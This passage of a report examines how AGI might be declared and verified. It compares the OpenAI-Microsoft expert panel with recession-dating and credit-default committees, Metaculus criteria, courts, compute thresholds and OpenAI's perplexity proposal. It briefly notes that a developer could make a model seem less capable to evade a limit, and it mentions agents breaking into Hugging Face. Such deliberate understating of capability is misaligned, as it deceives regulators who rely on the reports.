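The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. The published terms gave neither Microsoft nor the experts a way to start a review. The arrangement therefore protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, but not against OpenAI delaying a declaration after building a system that met every common definition of AGI.

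The missing details could have decided a dispute. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator, and those two pick a third. If they can't agree, an outside body named in the contract chooses. Without such a fallback, Microsoft could have delayed a finding by rejecting every candidate. It would have gained from the delay because it was due to receive about 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI's revenue had been $50 billion a year (an invented figure), a 15-month delay would have brought Microsoft another $12.5 billion.

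Adding experts to a panel doesn't make up for poor access to the system. Suppose each of five experts has a 70 percent chance of judging a system correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. But if all five rely on the same misleading results from the developer, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the majority may be no more reliable than one expert.

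### How much outsiders get to see

OpenAI's current dealings with safety assessors suggest that access would have been a problem. In November 2026, the company announced that four research groups (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) would examine its internal models and safeguards. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual researchers and choose which employees they speak to. Apollo will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved.

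METR proposed in October that outside evaluators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones has an interest in the matter because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but it drew most of the restrictions it reports from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

Time also limits what a panel can check. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. They had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said those agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An AGI panel with a few days and a similar volume of records might also have to rely on AI to evaluate the system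 it was judging.

A contract could specify the access in advance. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes independent audits, and more than 30 co-authors have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes level 1 as roughly today's practice, with limited testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries. OpenAI and Microsoft could have required a particular level of assurance without agreeing on a definition of AGI.

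Public bodies tend to disclose more about their experts than the two companies did. The European Commission has published how it chose the members of its scientific panel on AI, including a limit of three nationals from any one country. Members serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity and sign a declaration of confidentiality. However, naming experts does not alone show that they are independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise a United Nations panel of 40 experts in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and for publishing no declarations of members' interests. They also object that the panel played down its disagreements, and that it relied on developers' own evidence after warning readers about such evidence.

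### What became of the panel

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft seems to have announced the appointment of any experts to verify a declaration of AGI. In February 2026 the companies said the AGI process was unchanged, which implies that a process existed on paper, but not that any experts were ready to carry it out. OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI, so there was no declaration for experts to verify.

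The panel lasted six months in its announced form, until the companies rewrote their agreement in April 2026. It had no case to decide, so it provides little evidence about whether expert panels can work.

### How economists date recessions

Most people in the United States accept the recession dates set by a committee of academic economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private nonprofit. The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that is spread across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It looks at employment, income, spending, sales and industrial production, but has no fixed formula for weighing them.

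A popular alternative rule is that two consecutive quarters of falling GDP make a recession. Early figures for 2022 showed two such quarters, but employers were still adding jobs and the committee did not declare a recession. In 2020 it used its discretion to declare one, although economic activity fell for only two months, from February to April, and its definition requires a decline lasting "more than a few months". It did so because the fall was so deep and affected so much of the economy.

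The committee also waits for enough data to avoid major revisions. It announced in June 2020 that the economy had peaked in February, but did not announce until July 2021 that the recession had ended in April 2020.

People accept the committee's recession dates largely because they can examine the same government statistics. The members have no obvious financial interest in the answer, and few contracts require a payment when the committee announces a date. The committee has also dated many recessions, so economists can judge it by its record.

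### How the credit market decides on a default

The committees that rule on credit default swaps have a lot of money at stake. A swap works much like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. Because many firms may hold swaps on the same borrower, regional determinations committees have since 2009 decided for all of them whether a default or similar "credit event" has occurred.

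Each committee has up to 15 voting members, ten dealers and five investors. Many of these firms trade the swaps, so they can gain or lose money from their own votes. The committee needs an 80 percent majority to decide whether there has been a credit event. With all 15 members voting, that means 12 votes, so the ten dealers can't decide alone. If the committee falls short, three outside reviewers decide. Members work from public information, and the committee publishes how each of them voted.

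On 1 March 2012, a committee decided unanimously that there had been no credit event on Greece's debt so far. Eight days later, after Greece had used legal powers to force a debt exchange on bondholders who had refused it, the committee decided unanimously that there had been one. The committee applied a detailed written definition that took into account whether Greece had forced creditors to take part.

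Detailed definitions can also create loopholes. In 2018 the investment firm GSO offered cheap financing to Hovnanian, a US home builder, which agreed to miss an interest payment on bonds that its own subsidiary held. GSO owned swaps that would pay out if Hovnanian defaulted. Hovnanian could afford the payment, so it technically defaulted without the financial trouble that the swaps were supposed to insure against. After a lawsuit, the parties settled and Hovnanian paid the interest. The following year, the industry changed its standard definition so that a missed payment would normally have to reflect financial weakness to count as a default.

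### What an AGI panel would lack

The table compares these committees with the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft announced.

| | NBER recession committee | Credit determinations committees | OpenAI-Microsoft panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Academic economists, publicly named | Dealers and investors, publicly named | No names published |
| Who can start a review | The committee | Firms that hold the swaps | OpenAI, by declaring AGI |
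| Criterion | Published and broad | Published and detailed | Unpublished |
| Evidence | Public statistics | Public information | Probably mostly internal to OpenAI |
| Usual time | 4 to 21 months | Days or weeks | No published limit |
| Second opinion | Nothing formal, but outsiders can check the data | Outside reviewers if the majority is too small | No published procedure |

The companies could have fixed most of the problems in the last column with a few more pages of contract. They could have copied the credit market's supermajority rule, outside reviewers and published votes. The panel could even have included interested parties, provided neither company could win without support from the other side or from neutral members.

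Other features are harder to copy. Recessions and defaults happen repeatedly, so a committee can build a reputation. A dealer that gains from a ruling this year may lose from the same interpretation next year, which gives dealers a reason to want consistent rulings. OpenAI and Microsoft would probably have faced the question of AGI only once, and neither would have switched sides if it had come up again.

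Outsiders also can't see much of the evidence about a new AI model, because its developer keeps it private. By contrast, an economist outside the NBER can look up how many people have jobs, and a bondholder can see that an interest payment has not arrived. The panel would have needed to see OpenAI's evidence and publish enough of it to persuade others, but OpenAI would have wanted to keep much of it secret.

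Economists also agree about most clear cases. They argue about when the 2008 recession began or ended, but hardly anyone denies that it happened. AI experts disagree about whether a system is AGI even when they are looking at the same test results. A panel could settle what a contract requires, but its members would first have to agree on that question, which divides their profession.

### Two fixed rules

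Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has tried to avoid this problem by requiring every question to have a criterion, written in advance, that will eventually settle it. In its best-known AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (January 2020) set four tests for a single AI system. Metaculus originally titled the question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so people who saw the later title were forecasting the same tests under a less impressive name.

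A harder question followed in August 2020, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The table sets out both criteria.

| Kind of test | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask it |
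| Language or knowledge | Scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | Averages at least 90% on a large question-and-answer dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Mathematics or programming | Reaches the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming dataset, counting only its first answer |
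| Game or physical task | Learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

Both questions require the system to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on a test question or describe its progress while playing the game. This excludes four separate programs that share a name, although the Charter's plural "systems" arguably allows them.

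Even rules written in advance can rely on a developer's word or a small panel picked by one person. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copied the rules, a developer can satisfy the harder question by demonstrating the system or by making a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria. A committee of the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen can also decide by majority vote. The weaker question uses a similar vote only if people disagree about whether a system qualifies.

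The Metaculus rules separate the date of the event from the date of the decision. Metaculus will use the day somebody first publicly described the qualifying system and its abilities, regardless of when the judges reach their verdict. The NBER also dates events in retrospect. A contract could do the same and require the parties to refund payments made between the two dates.

### Status and forecasts

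On 26 October 2026, both questions were still open on Metaculus. The table gives the median forecast on several dates.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | – |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

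Between August 2025 and June 2026, the median date for the weaker question moved later by 14 months, although AI systems were improving quickly. Forecasters may have concluded that nobody was about to run the tests. By October, that median had moved earlier by more than nine months, and the median for the harder question had moved earlier by almost two and a half years over eight months. GPT-6 Astra came out during this time and may have influenced both changes, but the medians don't show why forecasters changed their minds.

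In October, forecasters on the weaker question put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which was already a month in the past. Some may have failed to update old forecasts. Others may have thought that a system already in public use met the criteria and that Metaculus would recognise this later. Forecasters can therefore disagree about whether the event has already happened, even with a written rule.

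Metaculus has had less trouble with questions about what companies say. It asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and resolved the question as no. Anyone could check this without defining AGI.

### When a rule and its concept part

A rule can be easy to check and still stop measuring what its author intended. The Winograd Schema Challenge is an example. A typical question gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and asks what is too big. People answer from their knowledge of trophies and suitcases. The test's designers hoped that a program couldn't succeed just by learning statistical patterns from large amounts of text. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistical methods did far better than expected. Testers could still check whether a program had reached the 90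 percent mark, but reaching it had become weaker evidence of understanding.

A developer could also train a model specifically to meet the rule. It might further train an ordinary language model on school mathematics, Winograd sentences and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network that might be able to talk about its moves, but the extra training could make it worse at other work. The model could come close to satisfying the weaker rule without becoming more general, much as Hovnanian agreed to a default even though it could pay.

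The reverse can happen if a capable system never takes the tests. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, said in February 2026 that OpenAI's models had met three of the four weaker tests. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the conversation test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Companies have little commercial reason to make a model explore 24 rooms of a game from 1984, so the question could stay open even if a model were able to do it.

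Mollick's count is open to dispute. The rule requires one system to pass every test, and he named three models, though a newer model could presumably do what the older ones did. Outsiders also can't confirm how many SAT exams were in GPT-4's training data. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the conversation test was the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail. A short, friendly chat would be much easier to pass.

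The harder question's criteria are stricter than many people's idea of AGI. The software designer Andy Matuschak thought they described "a weak ASI", or artificial superintelligence. Few people could score 90 percent across a dataset covering 57 subjects and also solve 90 percent of the programming problems. But a system could do both and still be unable to keep a company's accounts for a year, which is ordinary work for a bookkeeper.

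Metaculus has also changed its rule, which was supposed to be fixed. In the older version that Manifold copied, a system needed an average of 90 percent and at least 75 percent in every subject of the dataset. By February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, only the average remained. A system with 92 percent in 56 subjects and 40 percent in the last would average about 91 percent, so it would have failed the old version but would pass the new one. For forecasters, such a change only reduces consistency, but it could have moved billions of dollars if a contract had used the rule.

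### The Marcus-Brundage bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists and jokes, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including things the text only implies.
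3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or from talking with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
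8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

This list covers a much wider range of intellectual work than the Metaculus tests, and training a model on a few old exams wouldn't help much. The pass mark is also stricter than it looks, because a system that did everything except write prize-worthy books and screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries would score seven, and Brundage would lose. To win, he needs AI to match the very best people in at least one of those three fields, which no common definition of AGI based on typical adults requires.

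Some of the tasks are much easier to check than others. A computer can verify a formal proof, and a lawyer can look up every case in a brief. But critics disagree about which books deserve a Pulitzer Prize, even when people wrote them, and a scientific discovery can take decades to win a Nobel Prize. If the total came to seven or eight, judgements about the books or discoveries could decide the bet. Two people who agreed to the terms can tolerate that risk, but it would be a serious flaw in a contract worth billions.

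### Asking the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel of AI experts a definition of AGI, rather than a list of tests, and asks them to forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Under this definition, a system must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this majority would form before 2100. If it does, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. These dates are much later than the 2030 median for the harder Metaculus question, probably in large part because the institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation and most of the panel must be convinced.

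This method has some advantages over the OpenAI-Microsoft panel. The institute can ask its experts whether AGI exists without waiting for a developer to declare it. The experts can also consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the institute wrote the question, such as a new kind of failure. One company would also find it harder to influence a majority of a large panel than two or three arbitrators.

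However, a majority only shows what the experts believe. Suppose 49 percent of them think AGI exists in one survey and 51 percent in the next. The institute could date the agreement to the second survey, even if AI had barely changed and two or three members had changed their minds or left the panel. Forecasters also have to predict other people's opinions. Someone who expects a qualifying system in 2035, but thinks most experts will doubt it for another five years, should answer 2040.

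Most of the experts would also have to rely on public evidence. If a developer withheld test results, they could reasonably hesitate even while its own staff knew that the system met the definition. The method works well for tracking informed opinion over many years, but the experts would need much better access to unreleased systems before anyone could use it to decide when a licence ended.

### Rules that can't adapt and panels that can

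Panels and fixed rules both require judgement, but with a fixed rule people use most of it before anyone knows the result. Aguilera Briones decided against an automatic scorer for definitions of AGI because it would hide its builder's value choices. A fixed rule hides its writer's choices in the same way. Choosing a video game and a pass mark in 2020 was a judgement about what matters in intelligence, even if anyone can now check the score.

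Making that judgement early helps, because neither side yet knows which answer it will want. But AI tests go out of date quickly. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, rose from below 1 percent to over 60 percent between March and September 2026. If two companies had written that test into a contract in the spring, they could soon have been arguing over a payment that depended on it.

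A panel can disregard a test that no longer measures anything useful. The NBER committee did something similar in 2020 when it gave less weight to how long the recession had lasted. But a panel with that much freedom could also disregard a good test because one company disliked the result, and outsiders might not be able to tell which had happened.

Committees in the credit market take a middle course. They apply a detailed definition to the facts, and the industry changes the definition separately, as it did after Hovnanian. The parties to an AGI contract could similarly fix the test and its conditions, leaving a panel to decide only whether somebody had broken those conditions or whether a task was faulty. Either party could call the panel, which would have a deadline.

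Fixing the tests in advance would work best for a contract of two or three years, during which the tests might stay informative. Under the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft's research rights could have lasted through 2030. Over those five years, the companies would probably have had to let the panel replace some tests, which would have made the choice of its members much more important. They would also have needed a rule about who could approve replacements, since after the first few results each company would know which tests favoured it.

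## Courts, governments and narrower legal thresholds

Panels and fixed rules bind only the people who agree to them. A court can settle a dispute even if one side objects, and a legislature can impose a definition on every company in its territory. A public authority could therefore give a verdict on AGI that developers couldn't rewrite on their own. One court came close to being asked for a verdict, but governments have mostly regulated capable models without deciding whether they are AGI.

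### Musk's request for a ruling

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. On 29 February 2024 he sued the company and Altman in a California state court and demanded a jury trial (Musk, 2024, *Complaint*). *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for ‘Flagrant Breaches’ of Contract* quotes his lawyers as writing, "On information and belief, GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm." Lawyers use "on information and belief" for something their client believes but can't yet prove.

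Musk wanted "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence", according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, so a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have excluded it from the licence.

The claim that GPT-4 was AGI was weak on most definitions. Even Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" called GPT-4 an incomplete version of AGI. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of 2023 only as "Emerging AGI", and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27 out of 100.

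The court might also have avoided deciding whether AGI had been reached. That decision belonged to OpenAI's board, so a judge could have asked only whether the directors had made it honestly. No judge had to choose an approach, because Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024. He filed a new one in federal court that August.

### What the 2026 trial decided

The federal case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and then profiting from it, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. AGI was part of that mission, so it came up constantly, but The Information wrote that it "eluded direct discussion". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" but one about broken promises. She also barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

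On 18 May, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). They didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and nobody had asked them whether it had built AGI.

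Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In late July, International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still reported only that he had promised to appeal. The Ninth Circuit appeal in its headline is from a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Even if Musk appeals and wins, the revived claims would concern a charity's promises, so the courts could resolve the case without defining AGI.

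### What a judge or jury would need

No court seems to have ruled on what AGI is. A court would most likely do so in a dispute over a contract such as Microsoft's, because courts generally decide only real disputes between parties with something at stake.

The judge would start with what the parties meant by "AGI". If the wording was ambiguous, as "most economically valuable work" is, lawyers could bring in drafts, emails and evidence of how the companies had behaved. An old email might show that both companies meant work weighted by wages. The ruling would establish what two companies meant in 2019, which may differ from what researchers or the public mean by AGI.

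The court would next consider evidence about the system. Unlike most others who might judge whether AGI has been reached, it can order a company to hand over documents and make its employees testify under oath. Musk's lawsuit made the 2019 contract public after nearly seven years. A court could also order OpenAI to produce the results of tests its model failed as well as those it passed, and perhaps to let the other side's experts test the model without its safeguards.

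In US federal courts, the judge must check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the conclusions. An expert could probably testify about how often professionals preferred a model's work to a colleague's. It would be harder to defend the conclusion that the system is AGI, because experts who accept the same results disagree about whether they show that.

The standard of proof could also lead jurors to find that a system meets a definition of AGI when it probably doesn't. In most US civil cases, the party making a claim has to show that it is more likely true than not. Suppose the evidence gives a 60 percent chance each that a system is highly autonomous, that it outperforms humans, and that it does so at most valuable work. Jurors who considered each part separately would find all three proven, but if the three are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only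 about 22 percent (0.6³). Legal scholars have argued about this problem for decades, and it matters more for a definition with several uncertain parts.

An event without a clear date also makes it hard to apply deadlines for lawsuits. California generally gives people four years to sue over a broken written contract. If a jury decided in 2032 that a system had become AGI in 2027, a company that had lost rights in 2027 might learn that its deadline to sue had already passed. Courts sometimes count the time only from when the injured party could have discovered the problem, but then the parties would have to argue about a second uncertain date.

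Courts are also slow. Nearly 27 months passed between Musk's first complaint and the verdict, and by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 several times. About three weeks before the verdict, OpenAI and Microsoft published new terms that no longer mentioned AGI. A finding about GPT-4 would have come too late to change much and would have bound only the parties to the case.

### Reviews by governments

A government could act faster, but only if a law gave an official the job of deciding whether AGI has been reached. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, three of the main laws on advanced AI, do not define AGI or let an agency declare it.

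The US Congress used its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 to direct the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including technologies that might lead to AGI. The committee is supposed to forecast developments, consider the risks and recommend policy for the department. Its members could report that they think AGI has arrived, but this would not change any company's legal rights.

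US officials examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. Under an executive order from June 2026, a developer may give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. Altman confirmed the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* and said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it". Brockman said the government had not raised anything that OpenAI needed to change.

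That is weak evidence of approval, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out, because the order expressly does not authorise licensing or advance clearance. The officials had no approval to withhold, and they gave no public verdict on whether Astra is AGI. The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the officials examined.

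The order does contain one official classification, "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) assigns using classified benchmarks. This classification has a named judge and a test, which is more than OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed about their panel. But outsiders can't see the criterion or repeat the test, and the label means that a model is capable enough to interest the government, a much lower standard than AGI.

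The European Commission has stronger powers, but it uses them after a model is on the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models if a developer's documentation is insufficient or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert. It can demand access to a model through a programming interface or to its source code. Under the AI Act, these evaluations are meant to check whether a developer is complying with the law or whether its model creates large-scale risks. The Commission can fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

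The AI Act requires a judgment about how general a model is. It covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from 2025, the Commission said a model would normally meet this description if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3, from 2020, took about three times that many. So a model can be "general-purpose" under European law and still be far below human level at most work.

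### Compute and revenue

Lawmakers who want stricter rules for the most capable models mostly identify those models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some also use the developer's revenue.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
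| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish safety information, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Much the same as California's | Similar duties from January 2027 |

OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that a federal framework should build on the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank.

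Inspectors can estimate training compute in two ways. For a common type of language model, the total is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

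The second estimate comes from the hardware. Suppose the developer trained this model for 52 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed. The total is again about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If a developer understated the amount of data, its electricity bills and chip records might reveal the discrepancy. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a legal brief is persuasive or whether the model understands anything.

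A developer can also calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so a government can impose duties before anyone knows what the model can do. A declaration of AGI, by contrast, would come after the system existed. Revenue is similarly easy to verify, because auditors already check it.

However, models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would have an equally capable successor in 2029 that took only 2.5 × 10²⁵. The successor would be far below California's threshold, although the original model was above it. A developer can also improve a small model by training it on a large one's answers, or improve a model's results without adding to its training compute by letting it reason for longer when someone uses it.

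Revenue has even less to do with ability. A new company with a very capable model and few customers would escape California's stricter duties, while a large company with a mediocre model could be subject to them. The revenue test is still reasonable, because California uses it to decide which developers can afford the extra work. The $100 billion profit threshold in the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft was reportedly meant to help show that AGI existed, which is much harder to do with a financial measure.

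Mistakes also do less harm under these laws than under an AGI clause. If California's threshold covers a harmless model, its developer has to write some extra reports. European lawmakers also let officials correct the result of the compute threshold. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that the model doesn't have the expected capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results and the number of users.

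### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI wants rules that depend more directly on ability. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company's head of global affairs called for mandatory, "capability-based" national regulation. The limits on superintelligence that OpenAI executives Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 would require developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They want to base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations, and call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

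To calculate perplexity, a tester has the model read a passage it hasn't seen and give a probability for each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. For example, a model that gave the right token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5. It would be about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two and a half equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

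Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had set out the reasoning eight days earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He considers perplexity a good measure of what a model learns in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Later training and prompting bring out abilities that pretraining has already made possible. The table shows the abilities he associates with different perplexities on OpenAI's own code. The perplexities assume natural logarithms.

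| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | About 2.0 | Unknown, but expected to be transformative |

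Pachocki's best argument is that perplexity should remain informative when other tests don't. Developers have to replace ordinary benchmarks once models master them, whereas OpenAI has tracked prediction scores since its early models. The measure would also work whether people or AI systems did the research. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the results. He wants developers to stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring models' written reasoning.

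### What perplexity leaves out

As Pachocki acknowledges, perplexity doesn't capture the gains models make after pretraining, which account for much of the recent progress in AI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly the same. On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 had already scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.

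The score also doesn't show where human level is. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next token. So a limit on AI "relative to people" can't be set at the point where a model predicts text as well as people do. OpenAI would need other tests to match scores to human abilities, and those tests would bring back the arguments about tasks and comparison classes.

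Equal improvements in perplexity may not mean equal improvements in ability. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, which would make it hard to choose a safe limit in advance.

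Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model can predict a common misconception well because many people have written it down. Mowshowitz accepts that scores and abilities have improved together, but doubts this shows how much one causes the other.

### Who would do the measuring?

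Different companies' scores aren't automatically comparable, because the companies use different test texts and divide them into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total error of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total error by the number of bytes gives both models the same score, 0.2.

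Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested a measure per byte for this reason. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two results can be compared directly because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. But Microsoft measured its own model, and Suleyman called its access to OpenAI's text "a special case".

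OpenAI has named nobody to check the scores. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the November proposal also does not specify where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Brockman accept that people will need some judgement to interpret the standards.

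An outside body could do the measuring with far less expert time than grading professional work takes. It could write or collect new text, keep it secret, and record the probability each model gave to each token that came next. The body would also need access to the base model, the version produced by pretraining, because later training can change the probabilities. Developers usually keep base models private.

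Secret text would stop a developer from improving its score by training on the test. But with a limit, a developer would be more tempted to make its model seem less capable. It might submit an early version, or stop pretraining just above the limit and add the remaining ability in later training. If an AGI clause benefited the developer, it would instead be tempted to exaggerate its model's ability. A regulator would therefore need records of the whole training process as well as the score.

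Securities law could make voluntary disclosure harder too. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December after listing its shares. He says that publishing a new measure of its models now might expose the company to legal claims because the listing documents left that measure out. A government that wanted comparable scores from every developer would probably have to require them by law.

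## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, no court, regulator or panel was responsible for deciding whether it was AGI. Executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia gave their own answers that week. People have since argued about exactly what the executives said and whether a test score of 99.9 percent supported their answers.

### What the executives said

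Altman spoke first, in a podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September. He called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. He also said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and say it had arrived. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he replied, "I don't think it matters."

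Brockman went further, though some of his remarks were firmer than others. In an interview with Stratechery recorded before the launch, he said "we're into the AGI era now" but didn't say which model crosses most people's threshold for AGI: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model".

At the press briefing for the launch, he made several more statements:

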